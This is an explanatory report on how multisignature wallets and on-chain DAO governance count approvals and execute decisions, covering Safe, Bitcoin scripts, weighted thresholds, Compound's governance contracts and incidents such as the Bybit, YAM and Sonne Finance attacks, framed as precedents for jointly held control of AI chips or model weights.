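# Multisignature wallets and DAO governance as precedents for code-enforced collective decisions

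## Keys, signatures and programs that hold assets

A multisignature wallet, or multisig wallet, is an account on a blockchain that acts only when enough of its listed keyholders have signed the same action. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose rules for proposing, voting and acting are written into programs on a blockchain. Both let people who may never have met control money or software together, and in both a program can carry out what the group approved without an official in between. People have so far used them mainly to manage cryptocurrency and the financial services around it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) put the treasuries that DAOs control at more than $30 billion.

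### Private keys and digital signatures

A private key is a secret number that lets its holder produce digital signatures. Each private key has a matching public key, which the holder can give to anyone. To sign a message, the holder's computer combines the message with the private key to compute another number, the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check that the matching private key was used to sign that message, without learning the private key.

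RSA, one of the methods in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the rulebook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is simple enough to show with toy numbers. The signer picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, n = 33, together with an exponent, e = 3. From the two primes the signer also works out a private exponent, d = 7. (The rule here is that e × d must leave remainder 1 on division by 2 × 10 = 20, and 21 does.) Suppose the message comes down to the number 4. In practice a hash function does this step: it turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, and any change to the data changes that number. The signature is then

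4^7 mod 33 = 16,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. Someone who knows only the public numbers computes 16^3 mod 33, gets 4, and sees that it matches. If a forger alters the message so that its number becomes 5, the check still gives 4 and the signature fails. But anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out d and sign whatever they like. Real keys use an n of about 600 digits or more, and the scheme is only as good as the difficulty of factoring such a number.

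Blockchains commonly use a different method, the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA), according to NIST's introduction *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018). ECDSA relies on a hard problem other than factoring, but the two keys play the same roles.

Textbooks call such signatures unforgeable on the assumption that nobody knows how to do certain computations, and that assumption looks weaker than it did a year ago. On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on other mathematics. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said it had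 received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collected that advice with other reactions to a US government warning. If Prince is right, ECDSA is affected, because it uses elliptic curves. Replacing it on a public blockchain may require many scattered users to switch to incompatible new software at an agreed time, which is much harder than updating a website.

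Thieves have mostly not needed to break the cryptography to steal cryptocurrency. Yaga and colleagues write that when the news reports such a theft, someone has almost certainly obtained private keys and used them.

The word "signature" is misleading here. In law, a handwritten signature is some evidence that a person held a document, read it and agreed to it, whereas a digital signature shows that a certain key was present in some computer when that computer did a calculation. Schneier (2000), in *CRYPTO-GRAM, November 15, 2000*, wrote that he had signed thousands of electronic documents, but his computer had done the calculation every time. A rogue program could show him one message and sign another, or copy his key and sign with it whenever it was needed, and each signature would pass every check. Asking the owner to confirm each signature does not prevent this. According to *Risks of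 PKI*, an essay on Schneier's website, even with a fingerprint scanner, malicious code could wait for the owner's approval and then sign its own message instead.

Schneier's remedy was a small separate computer with its own screen and keyboard, used for reading and signing. Many cryptocurrency holders now keep their keys in special hardware. This helps, but as Schneier saw, security then depends on that device and on whether the owner can understand what its screen shows.

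A public key also does not identify its owner. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim to be the President of the United States, so whoever checks a signature needs outside proof of whose public key it is. On most public blockchains nobody supplies that proof. An account is identified by a string of characters, and one person can open as many accounts as they want.

### Blockchains and smart contracts

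A blockchain is a ledger of signed transactions, usually with no central owner. Many computers, called nodes, keep identical copies of it. They gather transactions into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the previous block's header. If someone edits an old entry, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next block, so the other nodes can spot and reject the altered version. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, was the first widely known blockchain. Most of the DAOs in this report run on Ethereum, a later one.

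Nodes verify a transaction's signature before accepting it, but they cannot check whether the owner intended it. If a thief moves funds with a stolen key, the transfer generally cannot be undone. A bank can freeze or reverse a payment. The nearest equivalent on a blockchain is to persuade most participants to adopt software that changes the outcome, as Ethereum's participants did after a theft in 2016. Blockchains are therefore slightly less immutable than is commonly claimed, though owners cannot count on such a rescue.

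A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets or permissions and runs exactly as written when someone calls it. Nick Szabo defined the term in 1994, before blockchains existed, as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". On Ethereum, each smart contract has its own address. When a user sends a transaction with some input to that address, the nodes run the code on that input. They must all reach the same result, which the network then records. The result can be a payment, because the contract's address can hold funds just as a person's can. No password or bank officer controls the account, and money can leave it only in the ways the code allows.

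Because every node must get the same result, a smart contract cannot fetch data from outside the blockchain. Yaga and colleagues give the example of a cryptocurrency payment for a physical item. Nothing on the blockchain can show whether the item shipped unless a person or a sensor reports it, and the report may be false. Specialists call this the oracle problem. By itself, a smart contract can enforce rules only about things that exist on the blockchain, chiefly balances and permissions.

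### What "code-enforced" means

Suppose the seven-member board of a charity votes to pay a builder $50,000. The resolution is only a sentence in the minutes until the treasurer reads it, logs in to the bank and sends the money. Before paying, the treasurer might notice that the invoice looks forged, or that too few members attended for the vote to count. The treasurer might also delay the payment or steal the money. If the board objects to what the treasurer does, it can appoint a new one or go to court.

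Now suppose a smart contract holds the $50,000 and releases it to the builder's address once four of the seven members have signed. The contract pays as soon as the fourth signature arrives, so nobody has a chance to embezzle the money or check the invoice again before the payment goes out.

Advocates regard the missing treasurer as the whole attraction. *What is a DAO?*, an introductory page on Ethereum's website, contrasts the DAO, where the outcome of a vote takes effect automatically, with the traditional organization, where people must carry it out by hand. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had set out the aim in the project's 2013 white paper: to reproduce the legal trappings of a company or nonprofit while "using only cryptographic blockchain technology for enforcement". (The quotation appears in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, an article on the history of the term.)

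Members of a DAO still depend on whoever wrote the code, whoever can sign, and whoever can collect enough votes, so the Ethereum page overstates its case when it says that they need to trust only the code and not anyone else in the group. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries and notes that where execution is automatic, even a malicious proposal goes through if it meets the rules. A treasurer who received a resolution to send the entire treasury to a stranger would probably call someone to check before paying, whereas a program applies only the conditions written into it.

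### Two ways of counting consent

A program that acts on a group's approval needs a way to identify whose approval counts, and the simplest is a list. A multisig wallet stores the addresses of its signers and a threshold, the number of signatures it requires. Somebody chose each signer on the list, and the signers are often people or organizations who know one another.

A list works for a committee but not for a project with thousands of pseudonymous users. Giving each account one vote would be worse, because one person could open a thousand accounts and outvote everyone else. DAOs therefore usually count tokens instead of people. A governance token is a tradable unit that gives its holder votes, usually one per token. Projects give the first tokens to early users, developers and investors, and after that anyone can buy them on the open market. Feichtinger and colleagues compare them to company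 shares, which also carry votes and can be traded. There are exceptions, such as DXdao, where members earned votes by taking part and could not sell them.

Three signatures in a three-of-five wallet show that three particular keys approved. A token majority shows that whoever held most of the participating tokens at the relevant moment approved, and those holders may not be the same people as last month. Someone else has to decide to add a new signer, whereas a person can join a token electorate by buying tokens and can remain anonymous. But a list of signers concentrates power openly, since whoever controls three of the five keys controls the wallet. Tokens can in principle spread votes over thousands of holders, though in practice a handful of holders, or delegates voting on holders' behalf, control most of the votes in many DAOs.

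Many DAOs use both methods. Of the 48 that Pahari and colleagues examined, 24 vote on the blockchain itself, where a smart contract can count the votes and act on the result. The other 24 vote on an outside website, Snapshot, which is free for voters but cannot move any money. In almost every case, well-known members who sign for a multisig wallet then carry out the result. The token vote does not bind these signers, and they can decline to sign, so as a committee they have the control a treasurer would have. Among the DAOs that vote on the blockchain, 11 give a designated authority, typically a multisig wallet, the power to cancel a proposal before it takes effect. A thief who wants a DAO's money may therefore be able to target either the voters or a few signers.

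### Where such systems can fail

Some researchers propose that states jointly hold keys controlling AI chips or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so that certain uses would need signatures from several governments. Blockchain groups have run broadly similar arrangements for more than a decade, with enough money at stake to attract capable attackers. Because their ledgers are public, outsiders can reconstruct much of what went wrong.

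Failures can enter at four points:

1. Who holds the votes. An attacker may buy or borrow enough tokens to win a vote while obeying every rule.
2. Who holds the keys. A thief may steal enough private keys to meet a wallet's threshold, which is easier if one person or one company keeps several of them.
3. What the signers think they approve. The right people may sign with the right keys while their screens show them something other than the action they are authorizing.
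4. What the code does. Votes, keys and signers may all be in order, and the program may still contain a mistake that lets someone take the assets.

Feichtinger and colleagues divide attacks on DAOs in a similar way, into bribery, control of tokens, human-computer interaction, and flaws in code or protocol. They sorted 28 real incidents into these four categories and found them fairly evenly spread. They also found that audits, the security reviews that projects commission from outside experts, concentrated heavily on code, while most of the incidents involved human or economic weaknesses that auditors generally do not examine.

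## How a multisig wallet counts approvals and acts

Safe is a widely used multisig wallet for Ethereum and similar blockchains. Each wallet is a smart contract. Its threshold can be anything from 1 to the number of signers, whom Safe calls owners. Ethereum checks a signature on every transaction from an ordinary account, but it cannot do this for a Safe wallet, which has no private key. As the Safe Foundation explains, the wallet's own code therefore has to check the approvals.

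### One payment from a Safe wallet

In this version of the charity board example, the board uses a Safe wallet with seven signers and a threshold of four. The wallet has carried out 12 actions, and the board now wants to pay the builder 20 ether, Ethereum's own currency.

Someone must first write out the payment in full. In *Safe*, the wallet's main source code, George and Meissner define an action by ten fields. Four specify what the wallet will do: the receiving address, the amount, any instructions for a program at that address, and the type of call. Five cover the cost of running the transaction. The last is a counter that started at 0 and goes up by one with every action that signers approve, so this payment, which follows 12 earlier actions, gets number 12.

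Software then hashes the ten fields together with the wallet's address and the ID number of its blockchain. Each signer who agrees signs the hash with their private key. Signing costs nothing and happens outside the blockchain. A server run by Safe usually shows the proposal to the other signers and collects their signatures, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025).

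Once four signatures exist, anyone, including the builder, can send the bundle to the wallet. Rivas and colleagues point out that the signatures on Safe's server count as public. Whoever gives the fourth signature should therefore assume the payment will happen, even if the board meant to wait until Monday.

When the bundle arrives, the contract does the following:

1. It computes the hash again from the submitted fields, using its own counter, and raises the counter to 13.
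2. It takes the first four signatures and works out from each one which address made it, a calculation that ECDSA allows. If someone has changed the amount or the recipient, the hash is different and the calculation gives a meaningless address.
3. It checks that each address is on the list of signers.
4. It checks that each address, read as a number, is larger than the one before.
5. If the signers have installed a guard, an optional program that inspects transactions, the guard runs its checks now and again after the payment.
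6. It sends the 20 ether.

If a check fails, the network undoes the whole transaction, including the change to the counter.

The counter prevents the builder from sending in the same four signatures next week and getting paid twice. By then, the contract would hash the payment with the number 13, so the old signatures would no longer match.

Step 4 requires each signer's address to be larger than the one before it, which ensures that four different signers approved. If their addresses are 14, 27, 52 and 80, the bundle has to list them in that order. If someone submits 14, 27, 27, 52, the contract rejects the bundle because the second 27 is not larger than the first. Checking that the four signatures differ would not be enough, because anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a different one that is also valid for the same message. George and Meissner mention this in a comment but don't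 prevent it, which is fine because their code compares signers.

The wallet accepts approvals from other smart contracts as well as from people with keys, according to the Safe Foundation's *Signatures*. One signer could therefore be a second multisig wallet with its own signers and threshold.

The ten fields do not include an expiry date, and a signer cannot withdraw a signature. If four signers have already signed, the board's practical remedy is to get a different action with number 12 executed first. Some newer designs set a time limit. In a multisig program for the Aleo blockchain, which the security firm zkSecurity audited in December 2025, each round of signing expires if it takes too long.

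### Bitcoin's m-of-n scripts

Bitcoin had a simpler version of this years earlier. Andresen (2011), in *M-of-N Standard Transactions*, proposed a standard form for a short script that locks a sum of bitcoin until m of n listed keys have signed. For a sale with a possible dispute, the script would be

`2 {buyer} {seller} {agent} 3 OP_CHECKMULTISIG`

where each name in braces stands for a public key. If the sale goes well, the buyer and seller both sign and the seller gets paid. If they quarrel, the agent decides by signing with one of them. The agent alone cannot take the money.

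In Bitcoin, the approval rule applies to particular coins, whereas in Safe it applies to an account that continues to exist after each payment. Bitcoin therefore doesn't need many of Safe's mechanisms. It needs no counter to prevent a payment from being repeated, because nobody can spend the same coins twice. The script also has no editable list of signers, so to replace one, the current signers must send the coins to a new script with different keys.

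The script also does nothing but release coins. A Safe wallet can call any program on the blockchain, so its signers can run a software project or a DAO's treasury with it, but they can also approve a disastrous transaction that is hard to read.

Even Bitcoin's short script had a bug. Its signature-checking instruction removes one item too many from working memory, so anyone spending coins from a multisig wallet has to add a dummy value for it to remove. Andresen kept the instruction because the dummy value adds one byte and every alternative would add more.

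In another of Andresen's examples, a customer and a security company each hold one key of a 2-of-2 script, so both must sign. The company confirms each payment with the customer before signing. If the company goes out of business, the customer can't spend the coins without its key. Andresen advised customers to insist on a copy of the company's key and store it offline.

### Unequal voting weight

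Safe and Bitcoin's script count every key equally. Several other blockchains let an account give its signers different voting weight. The rule is then:

act if w₁ + w₂ + … ≥ T,

where the sum runs over the distinct listed signers whose signatures are valid, each w is a signer's voting weight, and T is the threshold. An ordinary multisig wallet is the case where every w is 1.

The XRP Ledger, a blockchain built mainly for payments, has had this feature since June 2016, according to XRP Ledger's *SignerList*. The blockchain's own software counts the approvals, so no smart contract is involved. An account can list up to 32 signers. XRP Ledger's *Multi-Signing* gives the example of a company that sets a threshold of 3 and gives its chief executive a voting weight of 3, its three vice presidents 2 each, and its three directors 1 each. The chief executive alone can approve a transaction, and so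 can two vice presidents, one vice president and one director, or all three directors.

This is convenient, but the signers have a total voting weight of 12 and the threshold is only 3. The chief executive could sign one payment while the three directors sign a conflicting one, and both would go through. To prevent two separate groups from approving conflicting payments, the threshold has to be more than half of the total weight.

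The exact threshold matters a great deal even when it is above half. Suppose five members, A to E, have voting weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 9.

| Threshold | Fewest keys that can act | Members who can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 (A with B or C) | none |
| 6 | 3 (for example A, B and D) | none |
| 7 | 3 (A, B and C) | A |
| 8 | 4 (A, B, C and either D or E) | A, B and C |
| 9 | 5 | all five |

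With a threshold of 6, B, C, D and E together have exactly enough weight to act without A, but raising the threshold to 7 leaves them one short and gives A a veto. A member has a veto whenever everyone else's combined weight is less than the threshold. Because the veto doesn't have to be written into the rules, a group that moves its threshold from 6 to 7 to be a little safer may not notice that it has created one.

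Now suppose A loses the key. At threshold 6 the other four can still replace it if they all sign. At threshold 7 the wallet is permanently frozen, whereas a refusal by A to sign might have been temporary. The others cannot make a payment, give A a new key or lower the threshold, because each of these actions needs a voting weight of 7.

A higher threshold makes theft harder but a freeze more likely. In this example, if the threshold is 6, a thief needs keys with a combined voting weight of at least 6, and an accident freezes the wallet if it destroys keys with a combined weight of more than 3. If the threshold is 7, the thief needs at least 7, and destroying more than 2 freezes the wallet.

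The XRP Ledger is one of several blockchains with such a system, and they handle extra and invalid signatures differently. A Safe wallet with a threshold of four reads the first four signatures and ignores any others. On Stellar, another payments blockchain, a transaction with more signatures than it needs fails even if all of them are valid. Stellar's *Signatures and Multisig* explains that checking the extra ones would slow the network down. Sui, a smart-contract blockchain, allows up to ten keys per multisig account and rejects the whole bundle if one signature is invalid, according to Sui's *Multisig Authentication*. Sui's documentation also lists as an advantage that anyone can see who signed, which is impossible when keyholders jointly generate a single signature.

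A Safe wallet can imitate unequal voting weight if one member holds several of the listed keys. The group in the example would need nine keys instead of five, with three belonging to A. At a threshold of 7, A could lose up to two keys without freezing the wallet. But a thief who stole one of A's keys could end A's veto, because that key and the other members' six make seven.

### Changing the signers

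Signers change a Safe wallet's rules the same way they make a payment. According to the *addOwnerWithThreshold* entry in Safe's technical reference, they can add a new signer only through a Safe transaction. Only the wallet itself can call the contract's functions for adding signers, removing signers and setting the threshold. To use these functions, the signers create a transaction addressed to their own wallet, then sign and submit it like any other.

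The standard contract requires no more agreement to change the wallet's rules than to pay the builder. Four of the charity's seven signers can therefore remove the other three, and they can also lower the threshold to 1.

Stellar sorts operations into three classes, and each account can set a separate approval threshold for each class. Payments are in the medium class, and changes to the list of signers are in the high class. In Stellar's example of a joint account, any one of three friends can make a payment, but all three must agree to add or remove a signer. If one of them loses a key, the list of signers can no longer be changed, though payments can continue.

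Sui's multisig accounts, like Bitcoin's scripts, have rules that nobody can edit. According to Sui, an account's address is computed from the public keys, their voting weights and the threshold, so changing any of these gives a different address. To change the rules, a group has to move its assets to a new address. The holders of the old keys still control the old address and anything later sent there by mistake.

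A Safe wallet checks signatures against the list and threshold in force when the bundle arrives. If the board removes a signer, any signatures that person has already given for later payments stop counting. If the board lowers the threshold from four to three, a later payment that three members have already signed can go through without any new approval once its number is next in the sequence.

### Acting without the threshold

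Many multisig wallets can also act without approval from enough signers, sometimes only because somebody forgot to disable a key. An XRP Ledger account starts with a master key that can authorize any transaction by itself. Adding a list of signers does not change this, so XRP Ledger's documentation advises companies that want joint control to disable the master key. Stellar users can do the same by setting the master key's voting weight to 0, but Stellar's documentation warns that anyone who does this carelessly may lock themselves out permanently.

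On Safe, the other way to make the wallet act is usually through a module, a separate smart contract that the signers connect to their wallet. They connect it through an ordinary approved action. An overview that Safe published states that all signers must confirm this action, but the code that controls the wallet requires only the threshold. After that, the module can make the wallet act whenever the module's own rules allow it. George and Meissner's *Module Manager* describes modules as "extensions with unlimited access to a Safe". When a module sends an instruction, the wallet checks that the module is on its list of modules, but does not check signatures or the threshold. An ordinary guard inspects only the actions that signers approve, so modules need a guard of their own, which is also optional.

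People install modules for good reasons. The Safe Foundation's *Modules* mentions daily spending allowances, recurring payments, and recovery for signers who have lost their keys. The five-member group could have recovered its wallet after A's key disappeared if it had installed a recovery module beforehand. But a recovery module works by changing the signers without meeting the threshold, so whoever controls it can also take over a working wallet.

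Safe's *What is a module?* describes a wallet that needs three of five signatures but also has a module that lets an administrator act with one. A thief therefore needs only the administrator's key rather than three signers' keys, and the list of signers doesn't show this. Modules can also be faulty. In May 2026 an attacker used a badly written one to take about $3.2 million from 86 Safe wallets, according to the security firm Halborn (2026).

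A more careful arrangement delegates a narrow power. The Roles Modifier, part of a toolkit for DAOs called Zodiac, sits between a Safe wallet and the accounts that want to use it. Each account has a role with a list of permitted calls. As Gnosis Guild's *Zodiac Introduction* explains, the modifier passes an instruction to the wallet only if the caller's role permits it. Zodiac's example is a DAO that issues credentials to its contributors. Collecting signatures for every credential would be tedious, so the DAO lets one designated account issue them. Whoever writes the roles can also limit how often an account uses a permission and for what amounts.

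The safety of this arrangement depends entirely on the permissions. If a charity wants an employee to pay one supplier without asking the board, the role has to permit the token's transfer function, but it should allow only the supplier's address as the recipient. If whoever sets up the role leaves out that condition, the employee, or anyone who steals the employee's key, can send the tokens anywhere. The wallet still needs four of seven signatures for everything else, so the board may wrongly believe that the money is protected.

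Instructions that fit a role reach the wallet without any of the signers' signatures, so raising the threshold would not restrict them. In June 2026 Safe's *Zodiac Module Vulnerability* warned users about a flaw in two versions of the Roles Modifier. An update can fix a flaw in the code, but not a role that permits more than the group intended. Someone has to read each role and work out the worst thing its holder could do with it. The power to edit roles needs the same check. It belongs to an address that the group chooses when it sets up the modifier, and Gnosis Guild notes that this is typically a multisig wallet or a governance contract. If it is one person's account, that person can give themselves a role that permits everything.

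The last way around the threshold is to replace the code that counts approvals. A typical Safe wallet is a small contract that stores the address of a shared program and runs the code at that address, so anyone who can change the address controls the wallet. Signers can change it by approving a special type of call that runs outside code as if it were part of the wallet. Thieves tricked the signers of the exchange Bybit into doing this in 2025. A module can make the same type of call without the signers' approval. Wallets that rely on a shared program also fail if that program is destroyed, as happened to Parity wallets in 2017.

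Developers can also require a threshold of approvals for upgrades. In the Aleo system that zkSecurity audited, a program can block a new version until enough signers have approved it. Signers approve a hash of the new code together with its version number, so their approval applies only to that exact code, and nobody can reuse an old approval to bring back an earlier version with a known flaw.

The deployed program that counts those approvals can itself be upgraded, and it stores the address of an "upgrader". That address can be changed until someone permanently turns upgrades off. Unless the upgrader is itself a group with a threshold, the holder of one key can change the program for every wallet that relies on it.

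The auditors also looked at a token program in which a multisig wallet could create new tokens or pause trading. A single address with the right role could already do either of these through a separate route. In the version that went live, the developers kept the multisig route only for upgrades.

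## How an on-chain vote becomes an action

When a DAO votes on-chain, meaning on the blockchain itself, a smart contract called the governance contract runs the vote. It has no list of signers to check, so it must establish who may vote, how many votes each of them has and whether enough of them agreed. Many governance contracts descend from the ones Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service on Ethereum, introduced in 2020. Feichtinger and colleagues note that Uniswap, ENS and Gitcoin all use versions of them. There are 10 million of Compound's governance tokens, called COMP, according to the token's release note, *Comp and Governor*.

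### One proposal from start to finish

In May 2026 COMP holders voted to put about $58 million of Compound's reserves and investments under a new treasury committee. Compound's *Establishment of Treasury Management Program and Treasury Management Committee* (2026) gives the times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| May 3, 14:44 | The proposer publishes the proposal |
| May 5, 10:44 | Voting opens |
| May 8, 04:38 | Voting closes, with 1.88 million votes for and none against |
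| May 8, 04:42 | Someone queues the proposal in the timelock |
| May 10, 04:47 | Someone executes it |

Compound's documentation describes an older governance contract, which the DAO replaced in 2025, but the stages are the same. Submitting a proposal requires an account with at least 25,000 votes (0.25% of the supply), which keeps out spam. Someone with fewer votes can lock up 100 COMP and publish a draft, which becomes a proposal once other holders back it with 25,000 votes.

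Two days of review follow, after which the contract takes a snapshot of how many votes each holder has and uses it for the whole vote. Without a snapshot, a holder could vote with 1,000 tokens, send them to a second account and vote with them again. The snapshot also prevents anyone from voting with tokens they borrow and return within a single transaction, because the contract reads balances as they stood at the end of a block. But a holder who sells every token an hour after the snapshot can still cast all their votes, despite no longer having a stake in the result.

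COMP tokens count in a vote only if their holder has delegated their votes to an address, which can be the holder's own or that of someone who follows Compound more closely. Delegating does not move the tokens. A holder can name only one delegate at a time and can switch whenever they like, but a switch after the snapshot has no effect on that vote. Holders who have never delegated and then hear about an alarming proposal therefore have only the two-day review to delegate if they want their tokens to count.

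Voting lasts three days. Each vote is a blockchain transaction, so it costs a fee, and everyone can watch the running tally.

According to Compound's documentation, the whole process takes a week or more, but the treasury proposal took six days and 14 hours, probably because governance contracts of this kind usually count blocks instead of hours. Compound's first contract fixed the voting period at 17,280 blocks, or three days at 15 seconds per block. The security company OpenZeppelin (2020), which audited that contract, warned that votes could run too long if Ethereum slowed down. Ethereum instead sped up to about 12 seconds per block, so 17,280 blocks now take less than 58 hours.

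### When a proposal passes

In the code of Compound's first governance contract, a proposal passes if

F > A and F ≥ Q,

where F is the number of votes for, A is the number against, and Q is the quorum, 400,000 votes.

Suppose that holders of 450,000 tokens vote for a proposal and holders of 300,000 vote against it. The proposal passes because the votes for it outnumber the votes against it and exceed the quorum of 400,000. The winning side has 4.5% of the supply, and its decision binds everyone, including the holders of the 9.25 million tokens that nobody voted with. If there had been 390,000 votes for the proposal and none against, it would have failed because it didn't reach the quorum.

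A quorum usually means a minimum turnout, but Compound counts only votes in favor toward its quorum of 400,000. This is sensible because if votes against counted too, a proposal with 250,000 votes for and 200,000 against would pass, but would have failed if the opponents hadn't voted. OpenZeppelin publishes free code that DAOs can build on, and its guide *How to set up on-chain governance* describes a standard setup in which votes for and abstentions both count, so 390,000 votes for and 10,000 abstentions would meet a quorum of 400,000. The guide reports that most such contracts set the quorum at 4% of the supply, the same share as Compound's.

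The auditors found that Compound's written specification required more than 400,000 votes in favor, while the code accepted exactly 400,000. Compound kept the code as it was, so a proposal with exactly 400,000 votes for and fewer against would pass despite the specification.

In a multisig wallet, not signing is in effect a no vote, because the wallet still lacks that signature. Token holders who don't vote count neither for nor against a proposal, so opponents have to vote to stop it. Two groups, each with a little over 4% of the tokens, could therefore pass contradictory proposals in the same week if nobody opposed either one. A multisig wallet can rule this out with a threshold above half, but few DAOs could require half of all tokens, because so many holders never vote.

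### The wait in the timelock

A successful proposal next goes into a timelock, a contract that makes approved actions wait before anyone can execute them. In Compound's case the wait is two days. cursedid0l, in *Compound V2*, goes through the code:

1. Anyone can ask the governance contract to queue a proposal that has passed. The contract adds the delay to the current time, which gives the earliest moment of execution.
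2. The timelock hashes each action together with that time and stores the hash.
3. After the wait, anyone can ask for execution. The timelock hashes the actions again and checks that the hashes match the stored ones, that the earliest time has passed, and that it passed no more than 14 days ago.
4. The timelock crosses each hash off, so that nobody can run the action twice, and makes the call.

If nobody requests execution within the 14 days, the proposal expires. A smart contract runs only when someone calls it, so even "automatic" execution needs a person or a bot to send a transaction. Execution is automatic in the sense that anyone may send that transaction, so a single supporter is enough. Someone sent it for the treasury proposal five minutes after the two days ended.

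The wait exists mainly for Compound's users. A lender who dislikes a coming change can withdraw their money before it takes effect.

The governance contract counts votes, but it can only queue, execute and cancel actions in the timelock, which has administrative control over the rest of Compound. This makes the governance contract easy to replace. ScopeLift's *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025) did so with three calls, which in essence transferred these powers over the timelock to a new contract. The new contract extends the voting if support reaches the quorum late, so that opponents have time to respond. It also lets COMP holders change the quorum, the review period and the voting period by an ordinary vote, with no upper or lower limit on the two periods. Changing the rules requires no more agreement than making a payment, as with Safe's standard wallet.

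### Approved proposals that fail or go wrong

An approved proposal can still be impossible to execute. Ethereum limits how much computing each transaction can do, and OpenZeppelin's auditors pointed out that a proposal with too many actions could pass and then exceed that limit. Compound responded by capping proposals at ten actions. The 2025 contract has no cap, so proposers again have to watch the length themselves. The auditors also found that a proposal to make the same payment twice would fail. Both payments had the same hash, so the timelock would remove that hash from its queue after the first payment and reject the second. Since all the actions in a proposal succeed or fail together, the first payment would also be undone. Compound now refuses to queue such a proposal.

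All-or-nothing execution prevents anyone from executing only part of a DAO's decision. Sonne Finance, a lending service that had copied Compound's code, lacked this protection in May 2024. It knew that a newly opened, empty market was vulnerable to a certain kind of theft, and it planned to prevent this by placing the first order itself. But the approved steps were separate transactions that anyone could trigger. Dotcom, in *Common Vulnerabilities*, recounts how an attacker triggered the approved step that opened the market, left out Sonne's order, and took $20 million. Dotcom recommends combining the steps into one transaction or enforcing their sequence.

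### The description binds nothing

A proposal contains a list of calls to programs, which the timelock will make, and a description in ordinary language, which the timelock does not use. Compound's first governance contract publishes the description in the blockchain's log and does nothing else with it. The auditors observed that the description can be empty. OpenZeppelin's version uses the description to help determine the proposal's ID number, so nobody can change the wording afterward, but the contract does not check the wording against the calls.

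If a proposal's description reads "pay the builder 20 ether" but its call sends 2,000 ether to someone else, that person gets 2,000 ether when the proposal passes. In July 2022 an attacker tried this kind of mismatch on a DAO called YAM. The attacker submitted a proposal with a description copied from an earlier one about returning rewards to the DAO, but with code that would hand over control of the governance contract.

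In *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used language-processing software to check how well proposals' descriptions matched their code. Of the proposals they examined, only 34% described what the code would do at all, and about 10% explained it completely. Most of the proposals in their collection came from XDAO, a platform on which people can set up a DAO in minutes, so these figures may understate how often large projects explain their code.

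When a proposal's description fails to justify something its code does, the cause is usually carelessness. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such mismatches. Their software simulates a proposal's vote and execution, records each action, and has a language model look for a passage in the description that supports it. Among more than 10,000 executed proposals on Ethereum, they identified 69 that were clearly malicious and 475 that were irresponsible. The projects concerned have confirmed nine of the 69, so the classification of the other 60 depends on the researchers' judgment. In tests, the software caught about 98% of known mismatches, but nearly one in five of its warnings was false. A DAO could reasonably use it to decide which proposals a person should read closely.

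Even voters who read the code cannot always tell what a proposal will do. A call may send an amount that depends on a market price at execution, which voters cannot know in advance. Simulations can also mislead. When Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) went to a vote, the simulation linked from the voting website showed the proposal failing. The foundation explained in the description that the simulator had skipped a step and that the real execution should succeed, which it did. Voters who could not follow the technical argument had to trust the description over the one tool meant to check it.

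### How 48 large DAOs vote and execute

Pahari and colleagues chose their 48 DAOs from the Ethereum projects with the largest treasuries in May 2024, according to DeepDAO, a website that tracks DAOs. They excluded DAOs in which only a small group may decide and those that had not voted in the previous six months. For each of the rest, they read the documentation and the code of the governance contracts. They took the code from Etherscan, a site that compiles published source code and checks that it matches the code that is running.

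The sample is good evidence about rich, active, public DAOs. It probably makes DAOs in general look better designed than they are, since a project with a large treasury has more reason to pay for careful work. Some details will have changed since 2024, as Compound's governance contract has.

In all 24 of the DAOs that vote on-chain, anyone can trigger the execution of a passed proposal. Nine have no delay before execution, and the other 15 wait between one and three days. Users of those nine have no time to withdraw between the end of a vote and its effects, so the voting period is their only warning. Some DAOs also give little notice of the vote. Eight have little or no voting delay, so voting opens immediately or in the next block, while 11 wait between one and seven days.

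### Votes that signers carry out

The other 24 DAOs use Snapshot, a website that reads token balances from the blockchain and accepts votes that holders sign with their private keys. Votes there are easy to hide until the end, and Illuvium does this to keep people from following the leaders. In most of these DAOs, the result then goes to the signers of a multisig wallet.

The signers may refuse to act on a vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) lists the chance that a DAO will not honor a vote among the risks of voting off-chain. The signers may also be missing. Swerve Finance, an anonymously launched trading service, relied on a multisig wallet whose signers were prominent figures in the industry. According to Dotcom, nobody could find them when it was time to sign, and the project came to a halt.

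SuperRare, an art marketplace, deals with this partly by holding regular elections for its signers. It also checks the candidates' identities so that it can take a dishonest signer to court.

Another approach needs no trusted signers. With a tool called oSnap, anyone can put down a deposit and assert that an off-chain vote passed. If nobody disputes the assertion, the result takes effect. Anyone who disputes it must also put down a deposit. Token holders of UMA, the project behind oSnap, then decide who is right, and the loser forfeits their deposit. This makes lying expensive, but it leaves the DAO's disputes to outsiders. Pahari and colleagues report the argument that UMA's voters will judge these disputes fairly because they have little stake in them. That holds only if nobody with a large stake in the DAO also buys a large stake in UMA.

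### Optimistic and continuous voting

In an optimistic vote, a proposal passes unless enough people vote against it. Lido and Frax, two large financial projects, use this method for some decisions. It suits routine matters, on which few token holders bother to vote.

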